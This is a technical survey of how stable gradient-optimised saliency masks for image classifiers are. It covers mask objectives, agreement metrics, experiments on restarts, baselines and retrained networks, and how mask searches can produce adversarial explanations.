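# Stability of gradient-optimised saliency masks and the shape of classifier decision boundaries

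## Saliency masks, decision boundaries and what stability means

A saliency mask explains an image classifier's label by marking a small part of the picture that is enough on its own to keep the label, or one whose removal takes the label away. Researchers often find masks by gradient descent, which improves a candidate in many small steps. Two searches on the same picture can produce different masks, and some masks rely on quirks of the classifier that have little to do with the object in the picture. How often this happens depends partly on the shape of the decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate one label from another.

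### The classifier and its boundaries

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of these numbers. The label is the class with the highest score. We write f_c(x) for the score of class c and treat it as a probability. Our running example is a photograph of a robin on a garden fence, for which the classifier gives "robin" a score of 0.9.

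The decision region of a class is the set of all images that get its label, such as "robin". Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs with f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i(x) is the score for class i. Part of that set doesn't affect any label, because a third class scores higher than both. Paiton and colleagues remark that the boundaries describe a classifier entirely. This is true of its labels, but two classifiers with identical boundaries can differ in how steeply their scores change nearby, and a gradient search depends on that steepness.

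The boundary can run surprisingly close to an ordinary photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image that differs from a correctly classified one by a hardly perceptible change and yet gets a wrong label. To find one, they looked for the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong label l:

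minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

They solved this only approximately, but found such images for every sample they tried in every network they studied. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. Random noise rarely produces such images. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much weaker optimised changes made the network misclassify every digit. This matters for saliency masks because they are also found by optimisation.

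### From a photograph to a mask

A mask m is an array with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, or for each cell of a coarser grid. The value 1 keeps the original photograph x0 and the value 0 replaces it with a baseline x1, an image that is meant to carry no information about the class. The classifier then receives the blend

x_m = m·x0 + (1 − m)·x1,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If m is 1 over the robin and 0 elsewhere, and the baseline is a blurred copy, the blend shows a sharp bird in front of a smeared fence.

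Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the search for a mask into an optimisation problem. They considered replacing the removed part with a constant colour, random noise or blur. For blur, they varied the blur width from pixel to pixel, whereas the formula above blends the image with an already blurred copy. Their printed blur formula also reverses the convention for m used in the rest of the paper. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, use the blending formula but reverse the convention throughout, so their mask φ equals 1 − m.

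The deletion objective of Fong and Vedaldi looks for the smallest removal that destroys the class score:

m* = argmin over m of λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x_m).

Here ‖1 − m‖₁ is the sum of 1 − m over the whole array, which is the removed area, and f_c(x_m) is the class's score after the removal. The number λ is the penalty, in units of score, for each unit of area removed. Their main experiments used a grid of 28 by 28 cells and λ = 0.0001, so completely removing 100 cells adds a penalty of 0.01 and lowers the total if the score falls by more than that. Because the penalty is so small, a search will remove much of the picture before it leaves a robin score of even 0.1.

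The preservation objective looks for the smallest kept region that retains the score:

m* = argmin over m of λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x_m).

The penalty now applies to what the mask keeps, and the minus sign means that a higher score lowers the loss. Sagemüller and Verdier, who optimise whole sequences of masks, often found that the part that deletion removes first is not the part that preservation keeps longest. Sometimes the classification is so secure that almost any part of the object preserves it, which makes the choice of part arbitrary. In other cases it is so brittle that almost any removal destroys it.

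Gradient descent handles both objectives in the same way. It starts from some mask, forms the blend, runs the classifier, and computes how the objective would change if each mask value rose slightly. It then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the objective, keeps the values between 0 and 1, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 such steps, starting from the smallest centred disc that suppressed 99 per cent of the score (measured against a fully blurred image). For the blend, and writing a pixel as a single number, the score's sensitivity to the mask value at pixel u is

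∂f_c(x_m)/∂m(u) = (x0(u) − x1(u)) · ∂f_c/∂x(u), with the last factor taken at x_m.

Where the photograph and the baseline agree, as in a patch of even sky under blur, the difference x0(u) − x1(u) is zero, and so is the product. Only the area penalty affects the mask there, so the mask cannot mark that patch, however the classifier uses it.

The search is local, so it stops at a mask that no small change improves, and a better mask may exist elsewhere. Sagemüller and Verdier call the mask problem ill-conditioned, meaning that a slight change in the set-up can change the solution a lot. The usual remedy is a penalty that favours smooth masks.

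Two better-known kinds of heatmap involve no such search. A plain gradient map, as in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), shows how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel of the unaltered photograph, and takes a single backward pass through the network. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, weights each feature map in one of the network's inner layers by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap. Results about these heatmaps need not hold for optimised masks, or vice versa. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), a study of gradient maps, leaves open whether its findings on stability extend to methods that perturb the input.

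### Four kinds of stability

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when something that should not matter changes, and the term is of little use unless the writer specifies what changed.

The narrowest test of stability keeps the photograph, classifier and baseline fixed and changes only the search, by using a different starting mask, step size or λ. An optimised mask can fail this test, while plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM pass it trivially because they have no starting point.

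A different test changes the photograph slightly, by adding a little noise or shifting it one pixel. One strict version requires a fixed number L such that the explanations of two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this requirement among its stability axioms and notes that plain gradient maps do not meet it in practice. An optimised mask can violate it for any value of L, because where two quite different masks reach the same value of the objective, an arbitrarily small change to the photograph can switch the optimum from one to the other.

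Attribution maps of the same photograph can also vary when the classifier is retrained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) attributes this variation to random elements of training, such as the order of the data and the initial weights. Measured stability also depends on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps of chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning the whole network. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3's maps overlapped more (0.777, where 1 is full overlap) than DenseNet201's (0.699). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, the order reversed (0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201). They did not test optimised masks, but the reversal is a good reason not to call a classifier "stable" based on a single method.

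Finally, one can change the baseline by replacing the removed part of the robin photograph with grey instead of blur. It is less clear here than in the other cases whether the mask should stay the same. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places Fong and Vedaldi's method in a family of 26 methods that all simulate the removal of features. They differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. On this account, changing the baseline changes the method itself.

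*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives another list: small input changes, redundant features, model updates and shifts in the data. It omits restarts of the search, which don't matter for methods that have no search.

### Stability is not faithfulness

A saliency method can be perfectly stable and explain nothing. Suppose a method ignores the classifier and always returns a disc in the middle of the picture. Restarts, noise, retraining and a new baseline would all leave the disc unchanged, but so would replacing the classifier with one that has random weights. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) objects to a common stability measure because it gives a perfect score to an explainer that returns the same answer for every input, however wrong. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the same danger in minimising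 only an explanation's sensitivity to its input.

The disc does better than one would like on some benchmarks because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if the brightest point of its heatmap falls on the labelled object. On 1,000 photographs from VOC, Sagemüller and Verdier report 70.9 per cent for always pointing at the centre and 84.3 per cent for their own method. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, Fong and Vedaldi measured 27.93 per cent for the centre and 37.49 per cent for their optimised masks.

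The disc lacks faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness is hard to measure. Two common measures, which other researchers devised for text, closely resemble the two objectives. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the marked part remains, and should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the marked part is removed, and should be large. Shanklin and colleagues show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

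Sufficiency is also harder to interpret for optimised masks, because the preservation objective directly reduces the sufficiency drop. A good sufficiency value therefore mostly confirms that the search worked, and doesn't show whether the kept pixels are the ones that led the classifier to label the original image "robin". An adversarial mask, which keeps or changes the classification by triggering an unrelated response, may also do very well on these measures.

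An unstable explanation may still be faithful. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* argues that when explanations differ between neighbouring inputs, the difference may reflect the local decision boundary rather than a fault in the explainer.

### When two masks disagree

Suppose one run of the deletion search marks the robin's red breast and another marks its beak. One run may have got stuck at a poor mask. If both runs used the same objective, we can check this by comparing their final values and discard the mask whose value is clearly higher. Another possibility is that one of the masks is adversarial and exploits a flaw in the classifier. Or the question of which region to delete may have more than one answer.

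Sarpong and Commey give a small example of the last case, which they call "disagreement without error". The score is f = a·b, and both features equal 1 in the input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. It splits the credit evenly between a and b if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to b if the baseline is (1, 0), and both results are valid for their baselines.

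The deletion objective can disagree with itself even without a change of baseline. Let a be the breast and b the beak, with one mask value for each, and let both be absent from the baseline. The objective is then

λ(1 − m_a) + λ(1 − m_b) + m_a·m_b.

For any λ between 0 and 1, the function's lowest value is λ, and two masks reach it: one removes only the breast, the other only the beak. A search that starts near the full photograph with m_a slightly below m_b removes the breast. With the starting values swapped, it removes the beak. Both runs succeed, and the function has no irregularity for a search to exploit. Preservation keeps both features when λ is below one half. If the baseline is instead a blurred copy that leaves the breast's red patch recognisable but wipes out the beak, the score of the blend becomes m_b, the tie disappears, and every successful search marks the beak.

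When two runs produce different masks, the cause may be the search, the classifier or the question the mask is meant to answer. Elangovan and Ting consider a narrower version of this problem for heatmaps, asking whether a shift reflects the model's internal representations or the attribution method. For optimised masks, comparing objective values can only show whether the search caused the difference. An adversarial mask and a second legitimate answer can both reach a low value, and telling them apart requires knowing more about the classifier than its scores for the two blends.

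## How much optimised masks vary in practice

Researchers have varied the starting mask, the search settings, the input, the classifier and the baseline, and the optimised masks changed in each case. The apparent size of the change depends heavily on how they measure agreement between masks.

### Measuring agreement between two masks

The most direct measure is overlap, which is the number of cells that both masks mark divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose one deletion mask removes a 9 by 9 square of cells over the robin's breast, on a 28 by 28 grid, and a second run removes an equal square three columns to the right. Each mask removes 81 cells. They share six columns of nine cells, or 54, and together they cover 81 + 81 − 54 = 108, so the overlap is 54/108 = 0.5. Two random sets of 81 cells would share about 8 and have an overlap of about 0.05.

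Counting the cells in a mask with intermediate values requires a cut-off. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) instead compares the 100 highest values in each map. This suits finely graded heatmaps, but when hundreds of cells in a mask have exactly the same value, the choice of the top 100 is arbitrary.

Spearman's rank correlation compares whole maps by sorting each map's pixels by value and correlating the two orders. It is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. It can be high even when overlap is low. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared Grad-CAM heatmaps of ImageNet photographs before and after a disturbance and reported a rank correlation of 0.97, on a scale where unrelated maps get 0.5, but a top-100 overlap of only 0.31.

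Structural similarity, or SSIM, slides a small window over both maps and computes at each position

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values inside the window, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance. The constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 keep the division stable. The final score is the average over all window positions.

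SSIM overstates the similarity of small masks because it is exactly 1 wherever both masks leave the picture unchanged. If the two squares from the robin example were far apart, with no cell in common, their SSIM would still be about 0.73. On a picture 224 pixels wide, with an 11-pixel window, about 73 per cent of the windows would touch neither square and score 1, while the rest would score close to 0.

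### Restarts and search settings

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how seven attribution methods, including Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask with an added smoothness penalty, respond to changes in their own settings. They used four classifiers (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to withstand small adversarial changes) and 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four labelled correctly. For each photograph they made a reference mask, changed one setting, and compared the new mask with the reference by SSIM, rank correlation and a correlation of edge directions.

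Bansal and colleagues argue that Fong and Vedaldi's centred starting disc biases the search because most ImageNet objects are centred, and they used random starting masks instead. They measured the similarity between the mask from one random seed and the masks from four others. The average SSIM was 0.74 for GoogLeNet and 0.72 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.96 and 0.95 for the adversarially trained versions.

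Masks that barely overlap can still have an SSIM of 0.72, as the two squares show. The score also depends on mask size, so 0.72 doesn't prove that the masks barely overlap. Mask size could also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of classifier, but probably not all of it, since the masks for the adversarially trained versions were still 1.22 times as consistent on average across the three measures.

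The number of steps also mattered. Bansal and colleagues compared masks after the default 300 steps with masks after 10, 150 and 450, and found that the ordinary classifiers' masks varied a great deal. In one run on a photograph of a studio couch, ResNet-50's mask looked settled at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 319 and 449. The couch is an extreme case, which they chose because the two kinds of classifier differed so much on it. Still, it shows that a longer search does not necessarily make the mask settle, and that a user who stops at a round number of steps may get either a settled mask or a noisy one.

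This variation may not show up in a benchmark average. The insertion score tracks the class score as pixels return to a blank image, most important first, and higher is better. For ResNet-50 it averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.06 for a typical photograph. The localisation error, which measures how badly the mask misses the labelled object, averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.19. These differences between seeds largely cancel when averaged over all the photographs. Bansal and colleagues found that the average insertion score varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the seed, although including a run of only 10 steps inflates that ratio. An average that hardly changes between seeds is not evidence that the mask for any particular photograph is reproducible.

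Changing the weights in the objective can have very little effect over a wide range and a large effect outside it. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) optimised deletion masks for a network that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The network uses three-dimensional maps of grey matter, the tissue that the disease shrinks. The mask fills chosen points of the map with the highest possible grey-matter value until the network classifies the patient as healthy.

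To compare two masks, they divided the brain into 120 anatomical regions, added up each mask's removal in each region, and took the cosine between the two lists of 120 totals. A cosine of 1 means both masks spread their removal over the regions in the same proportions, and 0 means they share no regions. This measure is much less strict than overlap, because two masks can remove entirely different points inside the same regions and still score 1.

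The area penalty used by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues raises the amount removed at each point, 1 − m, to a power β. Masks made with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 had similarities of 0.97 or more. With β at 2, the mask's similarity to those made with β at 0.1 and 0.5 fell to 0.32 and 0.36. Removing a tenth of a point adds 0.1 to the penalty when β is 1 but only 0.01 when β is 2. The search could therefore remove a little almost everywhere without much penalty, and 97.5 per cent of the mask values ended up below 0.95. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that the mask still seemed, by eye, to pick out similar regions.

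### A changed input

In the same experiments, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues optimised separate masks for scans of the same patient from different visits, and for scans of different patients. The average region similarity was 0.94 within a patient and 0.80 between patients.

They also measured agreement by covering one scan with a mask optimised for another and recording the effect on the network. The probability of the correct diagnosis falls towards 0 if the mask hides what the network uses. It averaged 0.11 with a mask from the same patient and 0.58 with a mask from someone else. Masks from other patients therefore often failed to hide what the network uses, even though the step from 0.94 to 0.80 looks modest. Every search started from the same mask, so these figures leave out the variation between restarts. Masks from the same patient should not be expected to match perfectly either, since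 the disease may progress between visits.

The usual test for photographs is to alter the picture and compare the explanations before and after. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do this with rotation, sideways shifts, brightening, noise and JPEG compression, but they only compare pairs in which the classifier's top label stays the same. If the classifier calls a robin a wren after the rotation, the new map explains a different prediction and should look different. A score that included such pairs would not separate instability in the explanations from instability in the classifier.

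Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied the rule to Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and two other methods, none of which optimises a mask. The argument extends easily to optimised masks, because their objective contains the score of one chosen class. They acknowledge that the rule accepts pairs in which the label stays the same but its score drops from 0.9 to 0.4. This limitation matters more for optimised masks, which trade score against area.

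The number of pairs the rule discards is less certain. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that a shift of 20 pixels preserved the label in only 0.1 per cent of cases, while noise preserved it in 34.5 per cent. They also give an average rate of 63.3 per cent for ImageNet, although the highest rates they list for the five disturbances average about 41 per cent. They did not fine-tune the classifiers for two of their three datasets, which makes labels easier to change.

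Their finding that rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does should be treated with similar caution. They compare the maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second map back, so an explanation that correctly follows the robin to its new position gets a lower score. Optimised masks also differ between two runs on the undisturbed photograph, so only disagreement beyond that level can count as an effect of the disturbance.

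Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also cite evidence that someone can deliberately craft an input whose explanation misleads while its label stays the same.

### A retrained classifier

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues trained their Alzheimer's network five times, each from new starting weights and on a different four fifths of the training data. The five networks performed similarly on held-out data, with balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for patients and for healthy people) between 0.86 and 0.90. The researchers then optimised one mask per network over the whole group of correctly classified patients.

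The five masks did not always overlap. The researchers listed the five regions that each mask removed most strongly, and every list included a hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. The fusiform gyri appeared in four lists and the amygdalae in three. The putamen, pallidum, thalamus and inferior temporal gyrus appeared in one list each. Anyone who had trained only one network might have reported the putamen as a sign of the disease.

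The masks changed less when the network stayed fixed and the patients changed. When masks were optimised on patients from a second study, the region similarities for the five networks were 0.92, 0.99, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.97. Each mask also reduced the probability of the correct diagnosis to below 0.001 for the other study's patients. The search produced nearly the same masks for both groups of patients, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the five networks' masks differ.

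*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022), a later review, describes the same pattern in five reruns of one network, whose masks differed although their performance did not. The masks may still be faithful, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of the brain, and faithful masks would then have to differ. It is therefore risky to read one network's mask as a finding about the disease.

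### A changed baseline

The blur radius determines what replaces the removed part of the photograph, so it belongs with the baseline, although Bansal and colleagues treat it as one more setting. They compared masks at the default radius of 10 with masks at 5 and 30. As the radius increased, ResNet-50's masks tended to become sparser and noisier, while those of its adversarially trained version tended to become smoother and more compact.

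Some change is expected, because the search gains little by marking places where the photograph and baseline nearly match. A narrow blur removes the fine texture of the robin's feathers but hardly changes the middle of its red breast, whereas a wide blur also washes out the red and makes those cells worth marking. This doesn't explain why the two versions of ResNet-50 went in opposite directions, which must be due to the classifiers themselves.

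There is less evidence for ablation paths, which are sequences of masks that replace a picture with its baseline step by step. Sagemüller and Verdier show results for two photographs with baselines blurred to different widths, and judge them notably but not fundamentally different. They expected the baseline to have an effect because it makes up a large part of the classifier's input for much of the path.

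Some baselines have a meaning of their own. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues fill brain tissue with the highest grey-matter value, which imitates the repair of shrunken tissue, so the mask shows where repair would lead the network to classify the patient as healthy. Filling the tissue with zeros would imitate further shrinkage, and the resulting mask need not agree with the first.

### When several regions are enough

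Even with the same classifier and baseline, different restarts can find different masks that are all correct, as in the deletion example with the breast and the beak. Real photographs may also contain several regions that are each enough to keep the label.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted such regions for the image classifier VGGNet on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and replaced the removed ones with zeros or a heavy blur. A region qualified as a minimal sufficient explanation if it retained at least 90 per cent of the original score and no smaller part of it did. They searched by adding patches one at a time and keeping the most promising combinations, so the count does not depend on gradient descent.

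About 80 per cent of the photographs had at least one sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. One photograph of a goldfinch had three quite different regions, each of which VGGNet classified as a goldfinch with high confidence. The widest search, which kept 15 combinations at a time, gave this distribution:

| Distinct sufficient regions found | No patch in common | At most one patch in common |
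|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

These percentages do not match the averages in the same paper. For regions that share no patch, Shitole and colleagues report a mean of 1.87 per photograph and a most common number of two. Their table, however, lists one region for 79 per cent of photographs and implies a mean of about 1.2. When regions may share one patch, the reported mean is 4.51 and the most common number is three. A cautious estimate is that at least about a sixth of the photographs have two or more separate sufficient regions. The true share may well be higher, because the wider searches found more such regions.

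For these photographs, two runs of the preservation search can both work correctly and still end on different regions. However, an adversarial mask might pass this test, as it might any test of sufficiency. Shitole and colleagues lowered the risk by rounding the edges of the patches, since sharp corners can act as false features, but rounding cannot eliminate it.

The usual scores are little help in choosing between masks. The deletion score, the counterpart of the insertion score, tracks the class score as pixels are removed, most important first, and lower is better. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two masks for the same image of a handwritten digit, one covering 25 per cent of the image and the other 89 per cent. Their insertion scores are 0.981 and 0.986, and their deletion scores are both 0.118. A likely reason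 is that both masks rank the digit first. Once the digit is in place, the class score is near its ceiling, so the unnecessary pixels added afterwards do not lower the larger mask's insertion score.

The opposite error also occurs. Singh and colleagues show an image for which a mask and its complement both keep the prediction. The mask then gets a poor deletion score because removing the marked part doesn't change the label, even though that part is sufficient on its own.

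The proposed remedy is a new score that subtracts the marked share of the image and rises when the unmarked remainder fails to keep the label. It clearly separates the two digit masks, which score 0.617 and −0.019. The score also builds in a definition of a good mask. If the robin's breast and head are each enough for the label, a mask of the breast alone loses points because the head still keeps the label, so the score favours marking both rather than the smallest sufficient region.

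Another option is to show people several regions at once. Shitole and colleagues arrange them in a graph that starts from sufficient regions and shows how the score falls as patches are removed. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a test in which people predicted how the network would respond when part of a photograph was hidden, using photographs with multiple explanations. The graphs raised their accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent. With a single heatmap, from either Grad-CAM or the optimised-mask method I-GOS, average accuracy was slightly lower than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that a single map led people to concentrate on one region and overlook the others.

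## Why gradient search finds adversarial masks

Searching for a mask by gradient descent is almost the same calculation as constructing an adversarial example. Both follow the gradient of a class score, and neither objective favours using the object in the image, such as a robin, over exploiting a flaw in the classifier.

### The mask gradient

Recall that the score's sensitivity to a mask value is its sensitivity to the pixel, multiplied by the difference between photograph and baseline. The difference comes in because raising m(u) by a small amount ε moves pixel u by ε · (x0(u) − x1(u)), away from the baseline and towards the photograph. A colour pixel has three values, and their effects add up:

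∂f_c(x_m)/∂m(u) = Σ_k (x0,k(u) − x1,k(u)) · ∂f_c/∂x_k(u).

Here k runs over red, green and blue, and the last factor is the input gradient at x_m. Suppose a pixel on the robin's breast has a red value of 0.8 in the photograph and 0.5 in a grey baseline, and the score rises by 0.02 per unit of red. If green and blue have no effect, the mask gradient at that pixel is (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.006. Sagemüller and Verdier obtain the same product at every point along an ablation path, but with the opposite sign, because a higher value in their masks means that more of the original image is removed.

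The mask gradient is the input gradient scaled by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Attackers follow the same input gradient to construct adversarial examples. A patch of sky can therefore get a large mask gradient because the score happens to be sensitive there, even if the sky has nothing to do with the label "robin".

### A search inside a box

The mask changes the photograph by δ = (1 − m)·(x1 − x0). Each pixel's change lies between 0 and x1(u) − x0(u), so the images that masks can produce form a box with the photograph at one corner and the baseline at the opposite corner. For a greyscale picture, the deletion objective becomes

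minimise f_c(x0 + δ) + λ Σ_u |δ(u)| / |x1(u) − x0(u)|, with δ inside the box,

where the sum covers the pixels at which photograph and baseline differ. This closely resembles Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples, though they measured the size of the change differently and allowed any pixel value between 0 and 1.

A mask is more limited than an adversarial attack in how it can change a pixel, because it can only move the pixel towards the baseline and, in a colour picture, usually moves all three colours together. But it can move the pixel much further. The attack that Fong and Vedaldi used in their tests changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, since an adversarial example should look unaltered. If the sky has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the baseline is grey at 0.5, a mask can darken any sky pixel by up to 0.3, or about 77 levels.

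### Many tiny effects

A linear score illustrates why so much freedom matters, though it does not model any real classifier. Suppose a picture has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and removing any one of them shifts the score by 0.001, up or down at random. No pixel matters more than any other, so there are no important pixels for a saliency mask to highlight.

Removing a random 5 per cent of the pixels, or 2,509, has little effect on the score because most of the shifts cancel. If each pixel shifts the score by 0.001, the typical total is 0.001 × √2,509, or about 0.05. A search can instead take all 2,509 pixels from the half whose removal lowers the score. Their shifts all add up, so the score falls by about 2.5, 50 times as much.

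Suppose the score is the log-odds of "robin", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. The random removal leaves the probability at about 0.9, while the best removal reduces it to about 0.42. This mask changes the label by covering only a twentieth of the picture, so it scores very well as an explanation under the deletion objective.

The mask would also be very unstable between restarts. About 25,000 pixels are equally good choices, and two searches that each pick 2,509 of them at random would share about 250, an overlap of roughly 0.05. The advantage of the best choice over a random one is the square root of the number of pixels removed. It therefore shrinks when the mask has fewer independent cells, which is one reason to use coarse masks.

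The factor of 50 does not carry over to real classifiers, because they are not linear and neighbouring pixels do not act independently. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a mask search can work as an attack. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for a mask that would explain the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The search started from a uniform grey image and restored parts of the photograph. A faithful method should restore nothing, because the class is not in the photograph.

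The search produced the absent class for every photograph on all four networks tested (VGG16, AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet). In one example, VGG16 classified a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a limousine with a probability of 1 when the mask restored only selected parts of it. However, Wagner and colleagues gave the search unusual freedom, with a separate mask value for each colour of each pixel and no penalty on area or roughness. The result therefore shows what an unconstrained mask search can do, and does not indicate how often ordinary masks are adversarial.

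### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two failures of this kind, on photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. In one, the mask had elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. In the other, it made sharp marks in the sky when it should have removed a pole standing there. Both masks stopped the network from classifying the image correctly.

The search that left the pole intact used a constant colour as its baseline. Its penalties on area and roughness had the same weights as in Fong and Vedaldi's main experiments, which used blur and mostly worked. The baseline is therefore a plausible cause, though the search also differed in lowering the five highest class scores together instead of one. For the cup, Fong and Vedaldi combined constant colour, noise and blur, and set both penalties to a tenth of their usual weight. Including blur evidently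 does not prevent artefacts when the penalties are that weak.

Fong and Vedaldi explain that constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily than blur does. The formula for the blend shows why. Let ∇ stand for the change in value from one pixel to the next. By the product rule,

∇x_m = m·∇x0 + (1 − m)·∇x1 + (x0 − x1)·∇m.

The first two terms are edges already in the photograph or the baseline. The third is an edge that the mask creates, and its strength depends on how much the photograph and baseline differ at that point. If the sky has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is grey at 0.5, a sharp jump in the mask creates an edge of 0.3 in the sky. With a blurred baseline, the mask cannot create edges in an even sky, but it can still create them near the pole, where blurring changes the picture.

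Replacing the removed parts of an image with noise adds fine detail there. If the noise stays fixed during the search, the search can also select the pixels whose random values happen to push the score in the desired direction.

However, Wagner and colleagues found that networks usually make more definite predictions for a blurred photograph than for a uniform grey image, which suggests that the blurred copy still contains information about the class. They chose grey for this reason and because its masks were easier to read, and used another method to guard against artefacts. Choosing a baseline therefore means weighing the new edges that a mask can create with grey against the parts of the robin that blur may leave in place.

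### Blends the classifier never saw

When a deletion search starts from the full photograph, only its first step uses the gradient at an image like those in the training data. Every later step uses the gradient at a blended image. Sagemüller and Verdier compare a half-removed object to a person half-blended into a picture of a hallway. People would see something more like a ghost than a person who is 50 per cent present, and the classifier may likewise put a half-blended image in an entirely different class. A mask that uses only the values 0 and 1 avoids such blends, but a photograph with grey holes is still unlike anything in an ordinary training set.

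*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes the same difficulty for input optimisation in general, where the search soon reaches inputs unlike the training data and networks respond to them unpredictably. The classifier has learned nothing about such inputs, so something else must determine its response.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the example of a classifier that judges whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a word, the method replaces it with a special mask token and compares the two outputs. The classifier never saw this token in training, so its output for the token depends on the random starting weights and the designer's choices of model and training settings. People expect an explanation to show what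 the classifier learned from data, but every explanation here partly reflects those weights and choices because it is computed from the mask token's output.

Hase and colleagues propose adding incomplete inputs to the training data. They trained text classifiers on each text and a copy that kept only 5 to 50 per cent of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

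High-scoring explanations were harder to find after the new training. Before it, a search over random word selections on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, had found explanations with a sufficiency drop of −1.5 points, meaning the model was slightly more confident in the label when it saw only the selected words. After it, confidence fell by 15.4 points even with the best selections. On another dataset, comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence after removing the selected words, fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that a search can push confidence to 1 or 0 more easily when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

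The fall in comprehensiveness is weak evidence for this, because a classifier trained on incomplete texts learns not to rely on any particular word. The SNLI result is more convincing, because training on short fragments should have made it easier to find a few words that are enough for the label, but it became harder. However, sufficiency changed little on the other datasets.

The same experiments show that gradients are not essential to the problem. On SNLI, a gradient search modelled on Fong and Vedaldi's did much worse than random guessing with the same amount of compute, scoring 53.2 on comprehensiveness against 87.4. Random guessing can find good selections in a short text, but it would be hopeless with 50,176 pixels, where gradients can guide the search. Hase and colleagues removed whole words and did not test images, so we can only infer how much unfamiliar blends contribute to adversarial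 saliency masks.

### Do odd-looking masks mean anything?

Researchers disagree about what to do with a mask that marks something apparently irrelevant. Fong and Vedaldi grant that artefacts are informative, since they explain part of the network's behaviour. But they try to avoid artefacts because they want to describe the network under normal conditions, in which such images almost never occur. Sagemüller and Verdier consider adversarial effects worth studying but hardly relevant to saliency, because the effects need not involve the features that led to the original label.

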